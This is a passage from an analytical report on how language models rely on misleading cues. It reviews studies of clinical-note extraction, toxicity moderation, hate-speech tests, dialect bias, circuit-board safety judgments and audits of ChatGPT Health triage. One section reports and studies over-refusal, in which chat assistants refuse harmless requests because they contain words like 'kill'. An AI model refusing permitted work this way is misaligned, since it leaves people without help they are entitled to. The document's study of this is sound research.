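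Sonnet's ranking accuracy did not show how much it relied on the proxies. In two conditions with six fields, it misranked similar shares of the pairs (27.3% and 25.8%), but its reliance on the proxies was +10.1 points in one and −8.1 in the other.

The researchers also tested Sonnet on hospital records of patients with diabetes, asking it to choose which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's insurer and source of admission, which have no natural order and were not part of the risk rule. Swapping them for values typical of the other racial group changed Sonnet's choices by only about 0.2 points on average. But Sonnet could still overreact to the insurer. When the researchers changed it from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid, and gave Medicaid enough weight in the risk rule to justify a 10.4-point change, Sonnet's choices shifted by 40.3 points.

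## Subgroup errors measured in real and realistic data, task by task

Because someone has to write the prompts for a paired test, it is often easier to take existing cases with known answers, divide them by some property, and compare a model's accuracy on the resulting groups. The radiologist who sorted chest X-rays by whether the patient had a drain used this design.

Measuring errors by subgroup shows where they occur, but often not why. As with the subtle hip fractures, a model may do worse on a subgroup without using a shortcut, because the cases may be harder, the labels less reliable or the facts less familiar to the model. A minimal pair largely rules out these explanations, but with existing cases researchers have to rule out each one separately.

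*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that process images and text and found them 31 to 50 percentage points less accurate on images with a misleading feature than on images without it. The paper attributes this gap to the feature, which is right only if the two sets of images are otherwise equally hard.

### Drug use that the notes don't record

Hospitals keep much of their information about patients' jobs, housing and substance use in free text. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could extract it. The models read the social history in a patient's notes and classified drug use as current, past, or none/unknown. The researchers measured the false positive rate, the share of notes without recorded drug use for which a model reported some.

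With no examples in its prompt, Llama-3.1-70B had a false positive rate of 66.2% when the notes recorded current or past drinking and 28.8% when they did not. For smoking, the rates were 61.1% and 29.8%. These groups overlap because many patients both drink and smoke. But the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of notes, so we can work out the rates for four separate groups:

| Recorded use | Notes | No examples | No examples, alcohol words removed | Three examples | Step-by-step prompt | Warning prompt | Up to eight examples |
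|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 146 | 19.2% | 15.8% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Smoking only | 76 | 47.4% | 43.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Alcohol only | 59 | 55.9% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 54.2% |
| Both | 86 | 73.3% | 65.1% | 51.2% | 34.9% | 45.3% | 39.5% |

To test whether the alcohol words caused the errors, Sakib and colleagues removed them from the notes. The gap between patients who only drank and patients who did neither shrank from 37 points to 25. The words therefore contributed to the errors, but about two-thirds of the gap remained. This may be because the deletion left misleading fragments. For example, "occasionally uses alcohol" would become "occasionally uses", which could easily refer to a drug. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the gap remained because notes about drinkers are longer or more complicated.

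Three solved examples reduced the errors in all four groups, but the same gap stayed at 37 points. It was 30 points with a prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 32 points with a warning not to infer one behaviour from another. With up to eight examples it was 48 points, although 59 notes are too few to draw much from that increase. The paper attributes the drop in the overall rate for drinkers from 66.2% to 33.8% to step-by-step reasoning, but that prompt also contained the three examples, which on their own lowered the rate to 48.3%.

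All these figures are false positives, so they can't show whether any prompt made the model more selective or only readier to answer "none".

The other models had similar problems, with some exceptions. Given three examples, Med42-70B, a version of Llama 3 specialised for medicine, had a false positive rate of 66.9% for drinkers and 16.2% for non-drinkers, a wider gap than the general Llama model's. Qwen-72B's rates were 62.8% and 46.9%, and smoking made almost no difference to its false positive rate (53.1% and 53.2%). Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on notes of this kind lowered its rate for drinkers from 73.1% to 32.4%.

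Among patients who drank, Llama-3.1-70B also had a higher false positive rate for men (71.2%) than for women (53.7%) when given no examples. Among those who did not drink, the rates were almost equal (28.4% and 29.1%). Sakib and colleagues interpret this as a second shortcut, based on gender, that compounds the first, but the evidence for it is weaker. The figures imply that only 41 of the patients who drank were women, so the difference is of borderline statistical significance, and Qwen had a lower rate for men (60.6%) than for women (68.3%). The men who drank may also have smoked more or had longer drinking histories than the women. Changing only the patient's gender in each note would separate these explanations.

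### Identity words and negations

CivilComments contains reader comments from about fifty English-language news sites. Its groups are built like MultiNLI's, but with identity words in place of negation words. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes a coarse version with four groups, based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions an identity such as female, black or Muslim. A finer version separates the identities, which gives 16 groups.

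Some of these groups are tiny. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) used a test set of 20,000 comments, of which 18,217 mentioned no identity. The Muslim group had 247 comments and the Jewish group had 83. At the full dataset's toxicity rate of about 8%, the Jewish group would contain only about seven toxic comments.

Better pre-training doesn't reliably help on CivilComments. *UNMASK* (2026) fine-tuned BERT and its more extensively pre-trained relative RoBERTa, and scored them on the 16 cells. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, about three points lower than BERT's. But RoBERTa did better than BERT on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. One possible reason is that a better grasp of grammar helps a model judge whether one sentence follows from another, but not whether a comment about Muslims is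 toxic.

MultiNLI contains cues other than negation. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) used a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair, so it could not compare the two. It was right on 54.3% of MultiNLI, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three answers. On new pairs written without the usual cues, its accuracy fell to 41.9%. This comparison shows that the data contains cues, but it doesn't measure how much a current language model relies on them.

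The evidence on language models is more direct for comment moderation. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 30,000 comments from CivilComments that people had judged harmless. GPT-4o-mini classified 1,381 of these as containing offensive terms. Every model wrongly flagged a larger share of those comments than of the others. Larger models wrongly flagged fewer comments than smaller models from the same families.

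Yet roughly half of GPT-4o's false alarms involved comments with no offensive terms. Both findings can be true because such comments are much more common. If exactly half of the false alarms in the CivilComments sample came from each group, an offensive term would make a false alarm about 21 times as likely (28,619 ÷ 1,381). A filter that corrected for offensive words would still leave about half of the false alarms.

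Wang and colleagues suspected that topics also acted as cues. They asked three models to imagine who had written a comment and in what situation. The models imagined political scenes more often for comments they had wrongly flagged than for comments they had judged correctly. The researchers also tested the effect of topic more directly by placing "In a discussion about politics" or a similar phrase before 5,000 harmless comments. Compared with a neutral phrase, mentioning politics raised the false positive rate by 0.3 points for GPT-4, 0.9 for GPT-3.5 and 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Mentioning Republicans raised it by 0.2, 1.2 and 1.1 points. Topic therefore affects the models' judgments, but too little to explain many of the false positives. The researchers also conclude that GPT-4 had the sharpest topic associations, although its decisions shifted less than the other models' in this test.

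The labels are open to dispute. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared language models' judgments with the CivilComments labels, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When a Llama model flagged as many comments as the human labels did, its kappa was only 0.30. It flagged 36% of the comments labelled toxic and 5% of the rest. Some of that disagreement surely comes from model errors, but some may come from comments on which reasonable people differ. If such comments are more common in one subgroup, a model will seem to do worse there even if it uses no shortcut.

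### The same hateful sentence about seven groups

Testing every subgroup on the same sentences rules out differences in difficulty. In HateCheck, a published set of 3,728 test cases, 421 sentence templates come in seven versions that differ only in the group they mention. Wang and Song (2026) used these templates in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* to test DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four did well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and harmless cases) between 95.3% and 96.6%.

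In the whole set, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. The statements about Black people included such slurs and those about most other groups did not, so the higher rate is not clear evidence of a shortcut based on identity.

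Wang and Song therefore calculated an excess error for each group:

excess error = average over templates of (error on this group − mean error on the other six groups)

GLM's excess of false alarms about Black people was 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Most of the original gap came from the choice of test cases. GLM does make errors on reclaimed slurs, which are a rare combination of cue and meaning, but the cue is the slur rather than the mention of Black people.

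The result was the opposite for missed hate speech. With the wording fixed, Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups. The difference was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. The models' explanations often changed along with their verdicts. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Of the 30 templates on which Hy4 missed hate against women, 22 showed this contrast. These explanations may not reveal how a model reached its answer, but the change in verdict can be observed without relying on them.

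To test whether the models had failed to recognise women as a protected group, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex, to the prompt. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically clear. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and adding it raised Hy4's excess for them from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

The fixed wording removes most differences in difficulty, but some differences in meaning remain. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to an identity. A threat against "that woman" is therefore easier to read as a threat against one individual, even though HateCheck labels both versions as hateful. This can't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening". The models may have learned that hostility towards a woman is usually personal,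 which would be a shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show how they learned it.

### When the labels contain the cue

Dialect raises a different problem because the training labels can contain the same error as the model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. The training labels showed the same bias. When annotators learned a tweet's likely dialect, they became less likely to call it offensive.

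Random labelling mistakes can create an apparent gap between subgroups, but annotators who treat a tweet's dialect as a sign of offence can hide a real one, because a model that copies their labels will look accurate in every subgroup. Splitting the test set by dialect won't reveal the problem unless someone relabels the tweets.

More recently, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reported a related result that does not concern toxicity. Six open models with 14 to 70 billion weights favoured continuations in Standard American English even when the preceding text was in African American English. The strongest trigger was negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Pairing texts in the two dialects is harder than swapping one identity word for another. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that in one widely used set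 of paired tweets, crowd workers followed instructions that led them to change vocabulary and formality as well as dialect. A model that responds differently to the two versions may be reacting to formality.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

Chat assistants are trained to refuse dangerous requests, which often contain words like "kill". Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program uses the same word harmlessly. This is a conflict case, and refusing it is called over-refusal. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reviews several test sets for over-refusal. XSTest contains handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench contains about 80,000 prompts.

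*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports refusal rates of 59% for harmless requests with alarming words and 8% for ordinary harmless requests. The first set came from XSTest and the second from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so they differ in more than their alarming words. XSTest's prompts were also designed to confuse models, so the 59% figure doesn't estimate how often users encounter this problem.

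Evidence from inside models strengthens the shortcut explanation. In a 2024 study that *Which Words a Model Fears* describes, Shi and colleagues traced over-refusal to models' attention to harmful words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) instead examines the wording left over when the openly harmful part of a training request is removed, which it calls a refusal trigger. For example, a request for a step-by-step guide to stealing a car would leave "a step-by-step guide to". Because this wording appeared in requests that the model learned to refuse, it may become a cue for refusal. In the paper's experiments, models' internal states for such triggers were closer to those for harmless requests they refused than to those for harmless requests they accepted.

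If this is right, a developer who looks only for frightening words will miss some of the cues, as with GPT-4o's false alarms about comments. But closeness between internal states is only a correlation, and many other features of a request could produce it.

### Missing information about a circuit board

Safety judgments can also fail because a model answers a question it should leave open. *BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) contains 298 scenarios about development boards, the small circuit boards that hobbyists and engineers use to build electronics. A model must decide whether an operation is safe, unsafe or impossible to judge from the information given. For example, a 9-volt supply is fine for the Arduino Due but exceeds the 5.5-volt limit of the Arduino MKR WiFi 1010.

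The researchers took the limits from manufacturers' documents and derived the right answers from them. In 41 scenarios, they left out a quantity that the answer depended on. The table shows the accuracy of six open models when the prompt included the board's rules and asked for a four-step explanation.

| Model | Limit violated | Clearly within limits | Information missing | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
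| Gemma-3-1B | 80.5% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 46.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.0% | 86.2% | 19.5% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.1% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7% | 55.2% | 4.9% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.8% | 51.7% | 2.4% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.4% | 91.4% | 14.6% | 65.8% |

The models scored 66.4% to 84.1% on violations but at most 19.5% when information was missing. The high scores on violations are partly misleading. Llama-3.2-3B scored highest, but it also called most of the clearly safe operations unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would be right on every violation and on 48.3% of all scenarios.

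The prompt supplied the limits, so ignorance of them can't explain the models' failures on incomplete scenarios. Random labelling errors probably didn't cause a gap this large either, because Yang and colleagues derived the labels by rule and checked many of them with a second model and human reviewers. But they did not identify a cue that misled the models. One possible cue is the numbers that the scenario does state, which are all within the limits. The models may also just have avoided the third answer, which they gave in 0.3% to 4.0% of all scenarios, although it was right in 13.8%.

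The six models have at most 12 billion parameters each, so the failure may not extend to larger ones. When GPT-5.6 labelled 220 scenarios as part of the quality checks, it agreed with the intended answer on 209, though its score on the incomplete scenarios may have been lower than this overall figure. The team revised some rules and scenarios after this check.

The pairs in the dataset are better evidence that a model ignores a decisive fact. Gemma-3-12B judged both versions correctly in 11 of 16 pairs that differed in the board, but in only 4 of 15 pairs that differed in whether a value was just below or just above the limit. Close numbers are harder to compare than distant ones, which may partly explain the second result.

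### Predicting the views of small groups

A stereotype can also serve as a cue, and the conflict group is then the questions whose right answer contradicts the stereotype. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) gave six models questions about people described by race and either gender or social class. When the text contained enough information to answer, the models were more accurate on the race-and-class questions if the right answer fitted a stereotype. On the race-and-gender questions, five of the six were more accurate if the right answer did not fit one. Simple reliance on stereotypes would predict only the race-and-class result.

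Developers also use language models to predict what share of a group would call a text toxic or unsafe. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on DICES, a collection of conversations with more than 100 safety ratings each. The model's squared error rose steadily as the target group became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. The error was also generally higher for less common racial groups.

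Amin and colleagues attribute this to sparse or stereotyped evidence about such groups in the training data. That would be mainly a problem of missing knowledge, the first kind of long tail, though a stereotype could also fill the gap. But the measured error has another source. Researchers estimate a group's true share from the raters who belong to it, and a narrow group has fewer of them. If the true share is f and there are n raters, chance alone adds

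f × (1 − f) ÷ n

to the expected squared error. With f = 0.5, this is 0.0025 for 100 raters and 0.05 for five. Even a model that knew the exact share would therefore seem 20 times worse on the smaller group. Unless an analysis subtracts this noise, a rising error doesn't show by itself that the model understands narrow groups less well.

A second experiment in the paper avoids much of this difficulty by comparing models with people. Human participants and language models both estimated what share of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. But people were significantly better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Noise in the true shares affects the results for both people and models, so it can't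 easily explain why people did better.

In four pairs of models, switching on the reasoning mode moved the estimates for non-binary people further from the true share. Judging from the written reasoning, the models seem to have shifted from predicting how the group would react to applying a general definition of toxicity. Such a definition gives reasonable estimates only for groups whose views are typical.

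## Audits of health advice and other deployed uses

An audit tests a product in the form the public uses. In most of the paired tests above, researchers sent prompts straight to a model. A product such as ChatGPT Health, the health service inside ChatGPT, adds its own settings and safety banners, and any of these can cause or prevent an error. Auditors still write the cases themselves, so they know the right answers but not how often such cases occur. Records of real use show what people ask, but they usually don't include the right answers.

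### The ChatGPT Health audit

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 30 invented scenarios. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. They entered each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions were combinations of four factors: the patient's race, the patient's gender, a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance, and a remark by family or friends, such as one that played down the symptoms.

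Three physicians had decided the right answers on a four-level scale. The table shows the results for the half of the cases in which they accepted only one level.

| Right advice | Scenarios | Right | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
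| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% in the last row became the headline result, but it comes from only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health rated an asthma attack too low in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) in 5 of 32. The 16 responses to each case are near copies of one another, so they provide little evidence about emergencies beyond that case. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the product had not really been tested 960 times if the variations hardly changed its answers.

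During the review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling these scenarios with the original two would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates the risk to a real user, because both depend on which emergencies the team chose. The team ran the later tests on 27 January, possibly on a different version of the model.

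A shortcut could explain the contrast between the two sets of emergencies. The asthma patient had raised carbon dioxide and could breathe out much less forcefully than usual, which the team considered signs of impending respiratory failure. But the patient could still speak in full sentences, which usually accompanies a milder attack but doesn't rule out a dangerous one. ChatGPT Health's explanations often mentioned this as reassuring. None of the 16 conditions removed this sign, so the audit has no minimal pair to test its influence.

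There are other explanations. A reviewer suggested that very urgent and very mild cases are rare in the training data, and Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted this as a possible reason for a general tendency towards the middle of the scale. Rarity could cause this without a misleading cue. The pattern may also reflect which scenarios the team happened to write, since there were only two to five per level. For the mild cases, ordinary caution may also play a part. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was too urgent in 95.3% of responses to mild cases without measurements and 34.4% of responses to those with them. A cautious adviser would also give more urgent advice when missing measurements made it harder to rule out something serious.

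The product's stated confidence was of little use for spotting its errors. It averaged 79.3% for right answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, and among responses to the same case, higher confidence was not clearly associated with better advice.

### How much the answer format matters

The audit's prompts required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how far this format caused the failures. They claimed in an earlier version that natural interaction "rescues" triage, but they withdraw that as a general claim in the current version.

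The earlier claim came from 17 scenarios of their own. Five models gave the right advice in 63.6% of cases under the exam format and 70.1% when they answered patient-style messages in prose. The effect was largest in the asthma case, where GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 attempts respectively when they had to choose a lettered answer, but in all 25 when they wrote freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

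The researchers then gave six models the 60 cases from the original audit, without the added remarks or barriers. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer separately. Two language models converted the prose answers to the four-level scale.

| Question and answer | Advice within the accepted range | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
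| Original wording, prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Of the four formats, patient wording with a prose answer is the closest to ordinary use, and it had the lowest overall accuracy and the most missed emergencies. Patient wording with a forced letter answer worked best overall. No format got the models to reliably recommend immediate emergency care for the asthma case without measurements. They recommended it in 4 of 12 attempts with the original prompt, 2 of 12 with patient wording and a letter, and none with patient wording and prose.

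However, the "misses" in prose were less serious than they sound. When the models answered patient wording in prose, every emergency rated too low was rated "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without measurements, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The judges scored only the main recommendation, not the conditions attached to it. In about 60% of all prose answers to patient wording, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient still had to find out or report, which a single-letter answer cannot express.

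The format therefore has a large effect on the measured error rate, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT Health's original misses were artefacts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product because it was unavailable in their region. They note that it rated only one of the four emergency cases too low in the reference version (a man whose race was not stated, with no remark or barrier). That comparison is fragile because, for asthma without measurements, the reference version happened to be the only one of the 16 in which ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care. From its average error rates, we would expect about two misses in the four reference cases.

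Each format produced a new answer, so their design also cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored, as they acknowledge. The right answers are also open to dispute. A physician on their team reviewed two sampled answers, on asthma and ketoacidosis without measurements, and considered advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours appropriate and safe in both. The three physicians in the original audit had agreed closely, but they worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. If the physician who reviewed the two answers is right, some of the recorded errors are disagreements about the standard of care.

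### A remark by family or friends

The clearest evidence of a spurious cue comes from the audit's borderline cases, in which the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted how often a recommendation differed from the one in the reference version. It differed in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without a bystander's remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one.

The reported odds ratio for the effect is 11.7. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, so the odds here are 8 ÷ 232 ≈ 0.034 without the remark and 32 ÷ 208 ≈ 0.154 with it, a ratio of about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within each case, and odds ratios shrink when we pool cases that differ in how easily they shift.

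Suppose a remark multiplies the odds of a shift by 9 in each of two cases. In one, the probability rises from 25% to 75%, and in the other from 1% to about 8%. The average probability rises from 13% to 42%, which gives an odds ratio of only 4.8. Both kinds of odds ratio are legitimate, but neither measures how many times as likely a shift became. In the audit as a whole, a shift became four times as likely, not 11.7 times.

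The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 3.7 to 36.6. If a case had a 5% chance of shifting without the remark, its chance with the remark would be 16% at the lower end of the interval and 66% at the upper end. The whole interval is above 1, which is good evidence of an effect, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because the estimate depends on only 40 shifts.

The direction of the shifts fits a simple shortcut less well. If ChatGPT Health treated reassurance from a relative as a sign that the patient was fine, its advice should usually have become less urgent. Only 21 of the 40 shifts went that way. The other 19 were towards more urgent advice, and at least 11 of them occurred with a remark, because only eight of the 40 shifts occurred without one. A reviewer described the remarks as false reassurance or alarm, so some may have been alarming, which would explain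 the shifts towards more urgent advice. If none were, part of the effect looks more like the instability that random text causes.

A shift in a borderline case is not necessarily an error, since either level was acceptable. Only 3 of the 480 borderline responses fell below the minimum safe level. A friend who has seen the patient may provide weak evidence, which can reasonably decide a close case. The remark had no significant effect in cases with one right answer that required care within 48 hours or sooner. The miss rate in those cases was lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%).

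The effect was much stronger in one model in the replication, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave it all 16 versions of the ketoacidosis case without measurements. It recommended emergency care in 8 of 8 versions without the remark and 1 of 8 with it. If the remark had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about once in 700 tries. For the asthma case, Opus recommended emergency care in 5 of 8 versions without the remark and 2 of 8 with it. GPT-5.2 recommended it in every version of both cases. The ketoacidosis result is good evidence that the remark changed Opus's advice, but it concerns a single case for which the right level of urgency is disputed.

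### Race, gender and suicide alerts

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or gender. Among the urgent cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health rated 19 of 112 too low for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The figures for women and men were also 19 and 16. In both comparisons the odds ratio was 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53. If a case has a 15% chance of being rated too low for a white patient, the chance for a Black patient could be anywhere from 8% to 57% within that interval. The audit therefore cannot exclude a large effect, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge for race.

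More responses to the same cases would help less than expected in detecting an effect of race or gender. Such an effect is easiest to see in cases where the advice could go either way, and this part of the audit contained few of them. Of the 35 misses, 28 came from the asthma scenario, where ChatGPT Health almost always made the same error, and most of the other scenarios had almost no misses. The prompts also stated race for Black patients but not for white patients, so they compared a stated race with an unstated one.

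The audit's results on suicide alerts are harder to interpret because including measurements in the prompt seemed to have opposite effects in two scenarios. ChatGPT can show a banner with a crisis line when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to prompts without measurements and in none of the 16 to prompts with normal laboratory results, which suggests that a harmless detail suppressed it. In another, it appeared in all 16 responses to prompts with measurements and only 7 to prompts without them. In the remaining five scenarios, it appeared in 2 of 160 responses.

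The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses when the patient had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, and in 23 of 96 when the patient had active thoughts but no method. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the alerts as inverted relative to clinical risk, which goes further than the data because each total comes from a single scenario. The alerts were clearly unreliable, which is a serious safety problem in itself, but no consistent cue explains when they appeared.

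### OpenAI's response and later versions

OpenAI's objection was similar to the replication team's. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that the study did not reflect typical use. Gizmodo also reported the argument that such questions can change the assessment of risk. This is a fair criticism of a test that forbids follow-up questions, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health would have asked the right ones about the asthma patient.

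The company also told Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model. The January audit recorded the underlying model as GPT-5-mini with reasoning. By June, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for free users, performed about as well as its frontier models on its own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). The audit's error rates may therefore be out of date. But a comparison between OpenAI's own models can't replace a repeat of the audit, because it doesn't measure how often either model misses a particular kind of emergency.

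CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) describes a feature added after the audit. It would give the model more measurements, which makes one of the audit's smaller results more relevant. In the audit, measurements raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% in the cases with one right answer. Among the emergencies, however, the model rated 56.2% too low with measurements and 46.9% too low without them. That difference could easily be chance, but all five missed ketoacidosis cases included measurements, and the model described the normal ones as reassuring in some of its explanations.

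### Clinicians and models on the same cases

Doctors may make the same errors as models when a misleading remark is added to a case. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, a July 2026 preprint by Nadkarni, Omar and colleagues, compares the two directly. Nadkarni and Omar were also on the ChatGPT Health team, so the two studies are not fully independent. The group wrote 100 cases in two versions that differed by one detail, such as a journey, a job or a family illness. The detail suggested a plausible but less likely diagnosis. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had fever, a cough and muscle pain for five days. The intended answer is a common respiratory infection, but the second version adds a recent trip to Nigeria, which suggests malaria.

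Clinicians answered 21 of these cases, and 22 models answered all 100. For each case, they had to choose the most probable of four diagnoses. The "three strongest" models in the table are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Who answered | Cases | Chose suggested diagnosis: without cue → with cue | Right with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21 | 2.0% → 27.8% | 54.6% |
| All models | 21 | 1.4% → 84.9% | 12.4% |
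| Three strongest models | 21 | 0.1% → 59.4% | 39.0% |
| Three strongest models | 100 | 22.6% → 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Three strongest, told to prioritise base rates | 100 | 15.9% → 25.6% | 68.5% |

When the cue was present, every model chose the suggested diagnosis more often than the clinicians did. The best model, GPT-5.5, chose it in 53.6% of the shared cases.

But the comparison probably overstates the usual effect. For the three strongest models, the cue raised the share choosing the suggested diagnosis by 59 percentage points in the 21 shared cases. The results for all 100 cases imply a rise of only about 20 points in the other 79. No clinicians answered those 79, so we don't know whether the clinicians' rate would have differed there too.

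The human figures are interim and come from 47 participants, including eight medical students. The 26 participants in the United States chose the suggested diagnosis in 40.7% of cases with the cue, compared with 13.2% for the 17 in Israel, so the average depends heavily on who took part. Participants often answered within about ten seconds. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may not apply to products that reason before answering.

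The right answers are also in some doubt. Clinicians agreed with the intended diagnosis in 86.3% of cases without the cue, which the researchers cite as outside support for those diagnoses, but agreement fell to 54.6% with the cue. The researchers had removed cases in which they thought the cue made the suggested diagnosis most likely, so the intended diagnoses in the remaining cue cases depend mainly on their judgment. Choosing malaria as the most probable diagnosis may be a mistake, but a doctor who thought a respiratory infection more likely could still sensibly test the traveller for malaria.

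Telling the models to prioritise base rates (how common each disease is) greatly reduced their errors. With this instruction, Opus 4.8 was right in 75.0% of cases with the cue and 74.8% without it. The cue's effect shrank, so the gain came from more than a general preference for common diseases. But the set has no cases where the cue makes the rarer diagnosis correct, so it can't show whether the model would still use travel history when it mattered. Telling the models to watch for rare and serious diseases instead raised the rate at which the three strongest chose the suggested diagnosis, to 73.5% with the cue and 42.2% without it.

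### Real use and other sectors

None of these studies measures how often patients receive harmful advice. When the journal's editors asked for data on actual use of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that none were available for their evaluation. Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test for such products is how they perform in real triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

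Researchers could use conversation logs to measure how common each kind of case is. OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users within weeks of the launch, according to Mount Sinai. If one user in 100,000 described an asthma attack like the one in the audit, that would be 400 people a day, and at the audit's error rate about 350 of them would receive advice that was not urgent enough. If the rate were one in 10 million, three or four people a day would receive such advice. We can't determine from the audit which rate is closer to the true one. One reviewer suspected that people in a true emergency would usually call an ambulance instead.

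Logs would also show how often users mention a relative's reassurance, whether the model asks a useful question, and whether the user answers it. To find out which advice was right, researchers would also need to link conversations to later diagnoses, with the patients' consent. They would have to follow up people who stopped writing, since someone who accepted bad advice might never return to the chat.

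The same design can be used in other sectors, but the right answer may be harder to establish. An auditor could submit one job application with and without a career gap, or one loan application with two different postcodes. But without an agreed standard for hiring, a changed decision wouldn't show which of the two decisions was wrong, and a lender observes repayment only for the loans it grants. Customer service is easier because a company's written refund policy can determine the answer. In moderation, successful appeals can reveal wrongly removed posts, but they don't cover harmful posts that stayed up or users who never appealed. Incident reports in every sector can prove that a failure happened, but they can't provide an error rate for a subgroup without the number of comparable cases that went well.

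## Finding subgroups nobody has named

Most of the tests so far began with a cue or group that someone already suspected. A radiologist had to notice the missing chest drains before anyone could score those patients separately. A developer who doesn't suspect a specific cue or group can check a random sample of requests, but this works badly for rare groups.

### What a random sample misses

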